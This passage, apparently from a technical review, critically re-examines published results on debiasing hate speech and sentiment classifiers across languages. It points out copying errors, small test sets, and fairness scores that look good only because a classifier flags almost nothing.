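These results look better against the jointly trained baseline than they would against separate models for each language. Lin and colleagues' separate models had an average macro-F of 70.02, and joint training lowered it to 68.21. Portuguese fell most, from 65.49 to 54.79. Debiasing for gender brought Portuguese back up to 61.71, a larger increase than the average macro-F gain for gender. All four debiased models have lower accuracy, macro-F and weighted-F than the separate models. The loss in macro-F is 0.8 points for gender, 0.9 for age, 1.8 for race and 2.1 for country. This comparison probably matters more to someone who needs a classifier for just one language.

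Within each of the five languages, the baseline gap for gender is identical to the one for age to four decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the two attributes have different pooled gaps and different gaps in the separately trained models. It isn't clear which row is wrong, so neither the fall from 0.0645 to 0.0358 for gender nor the smaller fall for age is reliable. The error also seems to affect the score Lin and colleagues use to measure how much debiasing one attribute widens the gaps for the others. For two of the general-purpose methods they tested, recalculating this score with the repeated 0.0645 as the gender baseline gives the published values.

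The pooled country gap is also hard to interpret because pooling can cancel gaps that run in opposite directions. At the baseline, the pooled gap was 0.0059, although the gap was 0.0431 in English, 0.0395 in Spanish and 0.0861 in Portuguese. Pooling mixes in differences between languages too, because a group with many tweets from a language with few false positives looks well treated. The rise in the pooled gap to 0.0152 might therefore reflect a change in how often the classifier flags tweets in each language, not in how it treats authors from different countries.

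The gaps within languages do not have this problem, but their average for country fell almost entirely because the Portuguese gap shrank from 0.0861 to 0.0515. The English gap grew slightly, from 0.0431 to 0.0460. The averages for country and race leave out Italian and Polish, where one group is very small. Lin and colleagues do not report true-positive gaps.

### Where the country loss comes from

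The averages give each language equal weight, so Portuguese, with less than 2% of the tweets, counts as much as English. This table splits the loss in accuracy for country by language:

| Language | Before | After | Change | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.22 | 87.34 | −0.88 | −0.18 |
| Italian | 72.43 | 69.09 | −3.34 | −0.67 |
| Spanish | 71.85 | 65.90 | −5.95 | −1.19 |
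| Polish | 87.48 | 87.00 | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| Portuguese | 61.40 | 64.56 | +3.16 | +0.63 |

Spanish accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues do not give the sizes of their test sets, but every Spanish accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/739, and every Portuguese one is a multiple of 1/285. If the test sets contain 739 Spanish and 285 Portuguese tweets, the Spanish loss is 44 fewer tweets classified correctly, and the Portuguese gain is nine more.

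If the test tweets have the same share of hate speech as the corpus, the published accuracy and F-measures imply that the Spanish classifier debiased for country flagged about 50 more harmless tweets and about ten more hateful ones than the baseline did. Its false-positive rate rose from roughly 32% to 44%. The gap between authors inside and outside Spain hardly changed (0.0395 before, 0.0379 after), so both groups had many more harmless tweets flagged, which a measure of the gap alone would not show.

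The Spanish AUC fell much less, from 0.802 to 0.783. The classifier still ranked the tweets nearly as well as before, and most of the lost accuracy came from flagging too many of them. A new threshold for Spanish would probably recover much of that accuracy without changing the debiasing. The overall AUC rose, mainly because the Polish AUC rose by 0.06.

If the languages were weighted by their number of tweets, the loss after debiasing for country would still be 1.1 points, with more than half of it from English. Small test sets therefore do not fully explain the loss, but something other than debiasing for country may have caused it.

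### Runs without demographic labels

To see what each part of their method contributed, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment for each attribute without the debiasing term, and then without language fusion. Without the debiasing term, training uses no demographic labels, so the "age" and "country" runs differ only in settings such as α and any remaining randomness. If the differences between attributes in the full method were real, the runs without this term should have much closer results than the full ones. The table gives the average accuracy of each run; the baseline's is 76.28.

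| Version | Age | Gender | Race | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.32 | 75.75 | 76.57 | 74.78 |
| Without language fusion | 76.80 | 75.58 | 74.10 | 74.38 |
| Without the debiasing term | 75.28 | 75.06 | 73.62 | 75.85 |

Without the debiasing term, accuracy still ranges from 73.62 to 75.85, a spread of 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 points between race and country in the full method. Macro-F varies by 2.0 points without the term and by 1.3 points in the full method. The runs without the term did not use the attributes, so differences of this size between the full runs are weak evidence that the attributes matter.

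The accuracy ranking of the attributes also changes between versions of the method. Race has the highest accuracy in the full method but the lowest without language fusion, although that version still uses the race labels. Country is at or near the bottom in both versions with the debiasing term and at the top in the version without it. Country is also the only attribute whose accuracy fell when the debiasing term was added to language fusion. This drop is the experiment's best evidence that debiasing lowers accuracy, but it comes from a single pair of runs that are 1.1 points apart.

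Spanish is again the main source of instability. Without the debiasing term, its accuracy was 69.96 in the country run and 62.92 in the race run. This seven-point difference is larger than the six-point Spanish loss in the full country result, even though neither run used country or race labels. The English loss for country may also not come from the debiasing term, because English accuracy was 87.34 with debiasing for country and 87.08 in the country run without the term.

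Lin and colleagues initialized the weights with one fixed random seed and report one run per setting. A fixed seed makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it does not show how much the result depends on that seed. The small test sets add further uncertainty. The standard error from the choice of tweets alone is almost three points for the 285 Portuguese tweets, where accuracy is near 62%, and about 1.7 points for the 739 Spanish tweets. Running five or ten seeds per attribute, with the same settings for all four, would make it possible to separate the effect of the attribute from chance.

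The fairness results are just as uncertain. For gender, the pooled gap was 0.0024 without the debiasing term and 0.0028 with it, so the apparent improvement on the baseline's 0.0126 needed no gender labels. For country, the gap was 0.0194 without the term and 0.0152 with it, so the rise from the baseline's 0.0059 seems to come from language fusion or chance, and debiasing may have reduced it slightly. By this measure, debiasing clearly helped only for age, where the gap was 0.0439 without the term and 0.0159 with it.

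Averaged over the languages, the gaps are smaller with the debiasing term for all four attributes, but the largest improvements are in Spanish and Portuguese. English has by far the most tweets, and there the false-positive gap was smaller with the term only for race:

| English false-positive gap | Age | Gender | Race | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the debiasing term | 0.0955 | 0.0301 | 0.0465 | 0.0342 |
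| Full method | 0.0964 | 0.0622 | 0.0428 | 0.0460 |

In English, the language with the most reliable measurements, the method may not have made the classifier fairer for age, gender or country. If so, the small losses and gains in accuracy in English do not reflect a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### Erasing the attributes from the vectors

In a more recent experiment on the corpus, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, edit the vectors that the language model produces and leave the model itself unchanged. They compute how each number in the vectors varies with the author's group. For an attribute with two groups, this gives a single direction in the vector space, which they remove by projecting all vectors onto the remaining directions. They do this once for all languages together and then for each language separately, because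 the direction that separates older from younger authors in Polish, for example, may differ from the shared one. A classifier then predicts hate speech from the edited vectors.

Unlike the contrastive term, this method does not use the hate speech label, so it can reduce accuracy where the groups' base rates differ. But it erases only a few directions, so much other information about the group may remain.

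Shao and colleagues measure the true-positive gap, so their results complement the false-positive gaps above but do not directly confirm or contradict them. The table shows their results for multilingual BERT using data from all five languages. The averages leave out race in Italian and country in Polish, where one group has only a few tweets.

| Attribute | Accuracy, English | True-positive gap, English | Accuracy, average | True-positive gap, average |
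|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.2 | 9.1 → 0.1 | +0.1 | 10.4 → 4.7 |
| Gender | −0.1 | 4.4 → 0.1 | +0.4 | 6.7 → 4.0 |
| Race | −2.0 | 4.1 → 0.0 | −0.3 | 5.4 → 5.2 |
| Country | 0.0 | 6.7 → 0.1 | −0.5 | 4.7 → 0.9 |

Country has the largest average loss here too, but the averages depend heavily on Portuguese, which has only 163 test tweets for age, gender and race and 197 for country. The Portuguese gain of 3.1 points for gender amounts to five tweets. Without Portuguese, race has the largest average loss, at 0.8 points, and the other three lose 0.2 or 0.3.

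English is more informative because it has between 7,373 and 8,746 test tweets, depending on the attribute. Erasing age, gender or country there nearly closed the true-positive gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Erasing race lowered accuracy by two points, or about 170 tweets, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test tweets. Using only English data to find the race direction lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and left a gap of 2.8. This is the clearest sign on the corpus that erasing race reduces accuracy more than erasing other attributes, although the contrastive method showed no loss for race.

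One possible reason is that a hate speech classifier needs many of the words that predict race in the English tweets. Slurs, swear words and words about feminism were among the best predictors of race. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of these words also predicted gender, and erasing gender barely reduced accuracy. The racial mix may also matter. The two racial groups wrote 62% and 38% of the English training tweets but 44% and 56% of the test tweets, so a link between race and hate speech in the training data may not hold in the test data.

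The Polish results need more caution. Shao and colleagues report that erasing race eliminated the true-positive gap and left an accuracy of 91.1%. But about 91% of the Polish tweets in the corpus are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have roughly the same accuracy and a gap of exactly zero. Macro-F would show whether the classifier was doing better than that, but they report only accuracy. Huang and colleagues had left Polish out of their race comparison because the groups were so uneven, with only about nine non-white authors. Shao and colleagues also describe the demographic labels as reliable because they come from user profiles, although the original check found that about one in six age labels did not match the crowdworkers' judgments.

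They repeated the experiment with seven larger language models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. In English, these models started with lower accuracy than multilingual BERT (79% to 80% on the age data, compared with 86.7%). Erasing age raised English accuracy in all seven, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and erasing country lowered it in all seven, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the models share their training and test tweets and a quirk in those tweets would affect all of them. Still, it suggests that erasing country may really be slightly worse for English accuracy than erasing age, even though age is easier to predict from the text.

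## General-purpose corrections and misleading fairness scores

The contrastive method requires a group label for each author during training. Lin and colleagues also tried the general-purpose methods SentDebias, FGM and PGD on the same tweets. SentDebias had the smallest average false-positive gaps within languages for age, gender and country, but mostly because its classifier flagged almost nothing outside English.

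### How the three methods work

SentDebias, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2020, assumes that a demographic attribute corresponds to a few directions in the vector space. To find the directions for gender, it takes sentences that contain words such as "he" or "mother" and makes a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. The model turns both versions into vectors, and the method subtracts each pair's mean from its two vectors, which leaves mainly the effect of the swap. Principal component analysis then finds the k directions v_1 to v_k along which these remainders vary most. Finally, the method removes those directions from the vector h of every text:

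ĥ = h − Σ_j ⟨h, v_j⟩ v_j

Here ⟨h, v_j⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far h extends along v_j. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and the only gender direction is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 0.8).

The method relies on word lists rather than the author's demographic label, so it is better suited to bias about the people a text mentions than to bias about its author, who may not use any gendered words. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) also criticizes the assumption that bias is linear, and points out that the directions depend on the sentences used to find them and on the choice of k.

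FGM (the fast gradient method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) are forms of adversarial training, which makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. In each training step, FGM calculates the gradient g of the classification loss with respect to the token vectors that enter BERT. This gradient shows which small change to the vectors would increase the loss fastest. FGM adds a change of fixed length ε in that direction:

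r = ε g / ‖g‖

The classifier then trains on the altered vectors as well as the original ones. PGD takes several smaller steps to find a more damaging change. It recalculates the gradient after each step and shortens r to length ε whenever r exceeds it.

In their standard form, both methods use the hate speech label but not the demographic label. The adversarial debiasing that Zhao and Gordon tested does use the demographic label, because it trains a second network to predict the demographic group. Lin and colleagues write that the perturbation keeps the model from identifying the author's attributes, but the standard method has no step designed to do this. A classifier that tolerates small changes might respond less to spellings such as "goin", but it could equally become less fair.

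### One set of predictions for four attributes

The table gives average performance over the five languages.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F | Weighted-F | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 76.28 | 68.21 | 75.22 | 0.758 |
| FGM | 75.63 | 68.27 | 74.89 | 0.807 |
| PGD | 76.16 | 69.07 | 75.70 | 0.800 |
| SentDebias | 67.50 | 50.86 | 58.82 | 0.524 |

Lin and colleagues report these results four times, under age, gender, race and country, and each method's performance figures are the same in all four, for every language. They evidently trained each of the three models once and sorted the same predictions by different demographic labels. The figures therefore cannot show whether debiasing for country reduces performance more than debiasing for age. They also suggest that FGM and PGD did not use the demographic labels here either.

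Only the false-positive gaps differ between attributes. These are the averages within languages:

| Method | Age | Gender | Race | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.0645 | 0.0645 | 0.0278 | 0.0562 |
| FGM | 0.0562 | 0.0685 | 0.0886 | 0.1065 |
| PGD | 0.1293 | 0.0763 | 0.0426 | 0.1062 |
| SentDebias | 0.0359 | 0.0286 | 0.0300 | 0.0266 |
| Contrastive | 0.0536 | 0.0358 | 0.0227 | 0.0451 |

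The identical baselines for age and gender probably come from the copying error described earlier. Even so, FGM and PGD did not make the classifier fairer overall. The race gap tripled with FGM, and the country gap nearly doubled with both. Both methods raised AUC by at least 0.04 but barely changed accuracy or macro-F, so they look more like general training aids than debiasing methods.

FGM's average also obscures a large drop in Spanish accuracy, from 71.85 to 64.55. The accuracies suggest that the Spanish test set has 739 tweets. If so, the published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged 149 of the 451 harmless tweets (33%) without debiasing and 221 (49%) with FGM. The AUC barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.795, so most of the accuracy loss probably comes from a poor threshold. More false positives also leave more room for a gap between groups, and the Spanish gap for age rose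 from 0.028 to 0.122.

### A classifier that hardly flags anything

SentDebias has the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier never flags a tweet. It has no false positives in either group, so its false-positive gap is zero. If s is the share of harmless tweets, its accuracy is s. Its F-measure is 2s/(1 + s) for harmless tweets and zero for hateful ones, so its macro-F is s/(1 + s). For the Spanish test set, s is 451/739, or 0.610. SentDebias comes very close to this useless classifier:

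| Spanish tweets | Never flags | SentDebias | No debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.03 | 60.22 | 71.85 |
| Macro-F | 37.90 | 39.42 | 71.58 |
| Weighted-F | 46.26 | 47.25 | 72.20 |
| Harmless tweets flagged, of 451 | 0 | 12 | 149 |
| Hateful tweets flagged, of 288 | 0 | 6 | 229 |

The SentDebias classifier found six of the 288 hateful tweets. It wrongly flagged only twelve harmless ones, so its false-positive gap could hardly be large. Even if one half of the authors had written all twelve, and both halves had written equally many harmless tweets, the gap would be 5.3 points. The reported Spanish gaps range from 0.1 points for country to 1.7 for race.

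By the same calculation, the Portuguese classifier flagged five hateful and ten harmless tweets out of 285. In Italian, the classifier flagged 26 of 238 hateful tweets and 46 of 629 harmless ones. In all three languages, never flagging anything would have been slightly more accurate. Lin and colleagues call the small gaps a "false fairness" and attribute them to a model that has learned too little and mostly predicts the easy category.

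The AUC was also poor, so a bad threshold cannot explain these results. It was 0.497 in Italian and 0.487 in Spanish, which means the scores used to assign labels carried almost no information about hate speech. In Portuguese it was 0.386, so harmless tweets tended to get higher scores than hateful ones. With 285 tweets, that is too far below 0.5 to be chance, but nothing in the method explains it.

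The row labelled Polish almost certainly describes Portuguese tweets, and the real Polish result is missing. The row's accuracy of 58.25% seems inconsistent with a classifier that never flags anything, which would score about 86% on the Polish test set because about 86% of those tweets are harmless. But 58.25% can't be an accuracy on the Polish test set, because it is not a multiple of 1/1638, as every other Polish accuracy is. It equals 166/285, and the Portuguese test set has 285 tweets. The row's F-measures also imply 173 harmless and 112 hateful tweets, exactly as in the Portuguese set.

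Without Polish, SentDebias lowers average accuracy from 73.5 to 69.8, a loss of 3.7 points instead of 8.8. Average macro-F still falls by 15 points, from 69.2 to 54.2. Accuracy understates the failure because most tweets are harmless.

English is the exception. SentDebias raised accuracy there from 88.22 to 89.84 and macro-F from 85.13 to 87.23. The reported AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.898, but its digits match the weighted-F of 89.83, so it may be another copying error. Because the English classifier works, its gaps are a better test of whether SentDebias makes a classifier fairer:

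| English false-positive gap | Age | Gender | Race | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.0583 | 0.0583 | 0.0562 | 0.0431 |
| SentDebias | 0.1128 | 0.0557 | 0.0528 | 0.0583 |

The gaps barely changed for gender and race but grew for age and country, although either the age or the gender baseline is probably wrong. So the low averages come from the languages where the classifier failed. Pooling all languages also makes SentDebias look worse, probably because it mixes in differences between languages. The pooled gap rose from 0.0306 to 0.0774 for age and from 0.0059 to 0.0343 for country.

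Subtracting a few directions from the vectors is unlikely to have ruined the classifier in every language but English. The pattern would be easier to explain if the model had learned the task only from English tweets, or if its underlying language model handled little besides English, but Lin and colleagues describe the setup too briefly to tell. The results are therefore poor evidence of how much SentDebias itself reduces the classifier's performance.

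### Harm to other attributes

Debiasing for one attribute can widen the gaps for others. Lin and colleagues try to measure this by comparing the within-language gaps for the other three attributes before and after debiasing. Their printed formula is

harm = average of min(new gap − old gap, 0)

This formula counts only improvements. If a gap grows from 0.03 to 0.09, the difference is 0.06 and the formula gives zero. If the gap shrinks by the same amount, the result is −0.06. The formula cannot give a positive number, but the published harm scores are positive or zero.

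Replacing the minimum in the printed formula with a maximum solves this for FGM. When age is the attribute being debiased, the gaps for gender, race and country grow by 0.0040, 0.0608 and 0.0503. Their average is 0.0384, close to the published score of 0.0383, while the printed formula would give zero. The maximum also reproduces FGM's other three scores and all four for SentDebias. For PGD, it reproduces the published age score of 0.0255 but is slightly off for the other three attributes, such as gender, where it gives 0.0432 instead of 0.0440. All three differences would disappear if PGD's age gap were about 0.132 instead of the printed 0.1293.

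The corrected formula measures widening gaps, but it also gives good scores to classifiers that fail. A classifier that never flags anything has no gaps, so its harm score is zero, the best possible. SentDebias has the lowest scores of all the methods, at 0.0007 for age, gender and country and zero for race. None of the three general-purpose methods debiased each attribute separately. FGM's four scores are averages over different selections from the same four changes, so they don't show that debiasing for one attribute harmed another.

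### Correcting BERT before fine-tuning

SentDebias did much less damage in an experiment on English text. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three gender corrections to BERT-large and to ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in several layers. The corrections were SentDebias, pretraining that included text with gendered words swapped, and Context-debias, which retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" become unrelated to those of words such as "she". They then trained the corrected models to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic online comments.

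Comments are grouped by the gender of the people they are about. The table shows averages over ten training/test splits, in percent or percentage points.

| Model and correction | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | True-positive gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, none | 89.6 | 93.4 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Swapped pretraining | 90.2 | 93.2 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Context-debias | 89.5 | 93.1 | 4.7 | 12.8 |
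| SentDebias | 89.8 | 92.6 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| ALBERT-large, none | 89.4 | 91.6 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| Swapped pretraining | 88.7 | 91.3 | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| Context-debias | 89.1 | 92.0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| SentDebias | 76.5 | 87.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 |

For BERT-large, no correction lowered accuracy by more than 0.8 points for either group, but none clearly reduced the gaps. The reported spreads of the gaps in the table are 2 to 5 points, larger than most of the changes. The small accuracy losses are therefore not evidence that a classifier can be made fair without losing much accuracy.

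The biographies gave a similar result. BERT-large had a true-positive gap of 13.5 points without correction and between 13.2 and 14.0 points with it. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of 98.4% for women and at 98.2% for men. These accuracies are so high that they probably average separate yes-or-no decisions for each of the 14 occupations. If so, each misclassified biography counts as two errors among 14 decisions, and a fall of 0.1 points would correspond to a fall of 0.7 points in the share of biographies classified correctly.

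Changing the training data for the task reduced bias more. On the comments, Tokpo and colleagues deleted gendered words and names from the training texts, which cut BERT-large's false-positive gap from 11.8 to 7.6 points. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points for comments about women and by 2.0 for those about men. Adding copies with the gendered words swapped cut the gap to 6.5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for comments about women and 1.4 for those about men.

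The losses were small except for ALBERT-large with SentDebias, whose accuracy for comments about women fell by 13 points. The standard deviation across the splits was 18 points, so training probably failed in some splits and worked in others. Combining SentDebias with deleted words made this worse, with an average accuracy of 68.5% and a standard deviation of 21 points. Those figures would fit about half the splits reaching 89% and the other half only 48%. Yet this combination had the smallest gaps of any ALBERT version, at 1.1 points for true positives and 2.1 for false positives.

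The same thing happened with BERT-large, where context-debias with deleted words had the smallest gaps and the lowest accuracy for comments about women, at 70.1%. If a classifier gives every comment the same label in some splits, its gaps there are zero, and averaging them with the gaps from successful splits makes the method look fairer. Reporting results for each split would reveal this.

### Tests of the vectors

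Some fairness scores measure associations in the language model instead of errors in the classifier, and can mislead in a different way. Tokpo and colleagues used two such tests on BERT-large, and a lower score is better on both. One compares the vectors of gendered and stereotyped words. The other measures how much the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" differ when it fills the gap in a sentence such as "_ is a doctor".

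| BERT-large | Vector test | Gap-filling test |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.675 | 1.301 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 |
| SentDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 |

Each correction improves the score on one test but leaves the other score unchanged or makes it worse. Anyone who used only one test could judge either correction a success or a failure, depending on which test they used.

Tokpo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of explicitly gendered words and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It matched 78% of them to the stereotypical gender before correction and 76% after SentDebias. Its confidence fell much more, with the average distance of its probabilities from an even 0.50 dropping from 0.20 to 0.02. The gender information had shrunk but was still there, so a task classifier could compensate with larger weights.

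SentDebias made BERT-large respond much less to gendered words such as "she". Swapping these words in a biography changed the model's predicted probability by 5.1 points on average without correction and by 0.7 points with SentDebias. However, the true-positive gap between women and men hardly changed, because their biographies also differ in other ways that the method does not remove.

### Later tests on general language tasks

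More recent work covers more methods but reports less about classification errors. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package of debiasing methods and tests eight of them on BERT with GLUE, a set of nine English tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. It measures fairness by testing whether BERT's vectors associate men with mathematics and women with the arts. A positive score indicates this stereotype, and a negative score indicates the reverse.

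The methods work in quite different ways:

- Word swapping adds copies of the training texts with gendered words exchanged.
- BLIND gives less weight to examples that a second network expects the model to get right.
- The embedding penalty pulls the vectors of word pairs such as "he" and "she" together.
- EAR encourages the model to spread its attention over more of the text.
- ADELE adds small layers and trains them on swapped text.
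- Selective training uses swapped text too, but updates only some of BERT's weights.
- EAT rescales the model's attention without further training.
- Diff pruning learns a separate set of changes to BERT's weights that brings the groups' average vectors closer together.

The next table shows the published average task score, the average after leaving out two problematic tasks, and two averages of the association scores.

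| Method | All tasks | Without two tasks | Association, with signs | Association, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 81.0 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Word swapping | 77.5 | 81.3 | 0.127 | 0.151 |
| BLIND | 76.3 | 78.8 | 0.073 | 0.092 |
| Embedding penalty | 74.6 | 80.9 | 0.117 | 0.203 |
| EAR | 78.8 | 80.8 | 0.049 | 0.247 |
| ADELE | 76.7 | 80.7 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| Selective training | 76.7 | 78.6 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
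| EAT | 74.8 | 78.3 | 0.095 | 0.204 |
| Diff pruning | 76.5 | 81.7 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues conclude that debiasing generally lowers performance, with word swapping and EAR as exceptions. But two tasks strongly affect the averages. WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, has only 71 validation examples. EAR raised the WNLI score from 38.0 to 53.5 by getting eleven more answers right, which accounts for EAR's entire average gain. BLIND and selective training both reached 56.3, the same score a classifier would get by always giving the more common answer. The other task, STS-B, asks for a similarity rating instead of a label. The embedding penalty lowered the STS-B score from 87.9 to 55.4, and BLIND has no score for this task.

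Without these tasks, BLIND, selective training and EAT lose about two to three points. The other five methods range from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.8. Each result seems to come from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call for repeated runs.

The average association scores can also mislead. EAR's published average of 0.049 is a fifth of the score without debiasing, but it includes a score of −0.762 on one task, which cancels positive scores on others. When signs are ignored, EAR's average association is as strong as without debiasing. Word swapping's published average of −0.127 should be positive, because its nine scores average +0.127. Selective training and BLIND reduce the associations most when signs are ignored, and both are among the three methods that lose the most performance. The third, EAT, loses slightly more performance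 but reduces the associations much less, so the results only partly fit a trade-off between fairness and performance.

A combined score can guard against some of these problems. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, continue BERT's training on masked words using sentences that name demographic groups, and concentrate on the sentences with the largest errors. Their main test, StereoSet, offers the model stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical ways to complete a text. One score is the share of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to a nonsensical one. The other is how often it prefers the stereotype, ideally 50%. The combined score is

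meaningful share × min(stereotype share, 100 − stereotype share) / 50

A model that chose at random would have a perfect stereotype score of 50%, but its combined score would be 50 out of 100. After ordinary further training on sentences about gender, race and religion, BERT chose the meaningful option in 83.8% of cases and the stereotype in 59.2%, for a combined score of 68.4. The method of Gandhi and colleagues changed these figures to 85.4%, 52.3% and 81.5. Across four BERT-type models and three training sets, the method raised the share of meaningful choices in ten of twelve comparisons and lowered it by about two points in the other two, both with ALBERT.

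These figures measure how well the models predict words. In experiments by Tokpo and colleagues, earlier corrections had little effect on classification errors, which is a reason not to expect the same improvement in a hate speech classifier without testing it.

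## Tweet sentiment and race

On the hate speech tweets, one method lost two points of accuracy on English when it erased race, and another lost none. Researchers have tested many more methods on a different collection of tweets, whose race labels come from dialect. Most methods lose less than five points of accuracy at telling happy tweets from sad ones when the two are equally common in both dialects of the test data. One method, which repeatedly deletes directions from the model's vectors, has lost 14 points or more in several experiments.

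### What a dialect label records

In 2016, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor released the underlying corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Their model estimated race from the author's location and the words in the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model assigned to African-American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE) with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as stand-ins for non-Hispanic Black and white authors.

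They created two tasks that needed no manual labelling. For sentiment, they labelled each tweet using lists of happy and sad emojis, then deleted the emojis. For mention detection, they deleted all user names, and the classifier had to predict whether the tweet had originally contained one. The sentiment labels are noisy. For example, "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy" is labelled sad. A small recurrent network trained on 166,000 tweets predicted race, as indicated by dialect, with an accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 81.2% for mentions and 67.4% for sentiment.

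A model assigned the labels in this corpus based on each tweet's dialect, so a Black author who tweets in standard English gets the SAE label, or is dropped if the model is unsure. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that the 80% cutoff selects tweets whose dialect is relatively clear. The data can therefore show whether a classifier treats two dialects differently, but not how it treats Black authors who write standard English. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) write that they used only attributes that users had disclosed themselves, which is wrong for this corpus because the labels were inferred.

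The race labels reflect topic as well as dialect. Elazar and Goldberg listed tweets whose race label almost all of their classifiers predicted correctly. The AAE examples include "Naw im cool", while several of the SAE examples are complaints about homework.

Results are hard to compare across papers because they use different versions of the data. In the sentiment data of *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 37% of the tweets are AAE. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) and *MUtE* (2026) use about 176,000 tweets, half of them AAE. A second classifier that recovers the dialect 63% of the time is therefore at chance level on the first version, but the same accuracy indicates substantial leakage on the second, where chance is 50%.

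### Training against a race predictor

Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training, as Zhao and Gordon did on census records. Here the second network, the adversary, predicts the dialect and minimizes its own error, L_race. The main network minimizes

L_task − λ L_race

so it improves by predicting the sentiment well and by making the adversary fail. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts. In practice, a special layer sits between the two networks. It passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so that a change that would have helped the adversary becomes one that hinders it.

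By the end of training, Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was right only about half the time, as if it were guessing. They then fixed the representation and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture to predict race from it:

| Task | Task accuracy, before → after | Race recovered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mentions | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |

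The fresh classifier still beat chance on both tasks. A likely reason is that the main network trains against only one adversary, and can defeat it by encoding the information in a way that adversary doesn't currently detect. Using five adversaries at once reduced the leakage for sentiment to 54.8%, but accuracy fell by another 0.9 points. With λ raised to 5, the network didn't learn the sentiment task at all.

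Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for sentiment but did not lower it for mentions, although it removed about as much race information in both cases. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the task as well as on how much information the method removes. Sentiment may be more closely related to dialect than the presence of a user name is.

### Does the remaining information matter?

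A classifier can recover a demographic attribute by exploiting quirks of one sample. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) that this had happened in the earlier experiments. They repeated the age and gender experiments, which use a separate collection of tweets by 436 people, and applied the resulting predictors to other texts. The table shows how often the predictors were right, where 50% is chance.

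| Test texts | Age, ordinary training | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary training | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| 100 other Twitter authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

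Even without adversarial training, the predictor was hardly better than guessing on other people's tweets. For gender, this is good evidence for Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that such leakage would not bias a classifier's decisions about new texts.

The evidence on age is weaker. There was no second set of tweets with age labels, so the drop could reflect the difference between tweets and hotel reviews. The 67.9% was measured on authors who were absent from the training data, so it can't be due to quirks of the training authors, but the 10,000 test tweets probably come from only about thirty people. Oddly, age also became easier to recover from blogs after adversarial training.

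Elazar and Goldberg applied their race predictor to 166,000 new tweets, where it scored 59.7%, higher than before. This is expected if the race labels depend on the words, because the same words will identify the dialect in any sample labelled the same way. The result doesn't show that the predictor would work for self-reported race.

Barrett and colleagues accept that adversarial training can fail to remove information, and a later experiment with BERT shows a much clearer failure. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations from biographies while training it against a gender predictor. The predictor ended up close to chance, but a new classifier recovered gender 99% of the time. The true-positive gap did not shrink, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 points because the method had achieved almost nothing.

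### Removing directions from the vectors

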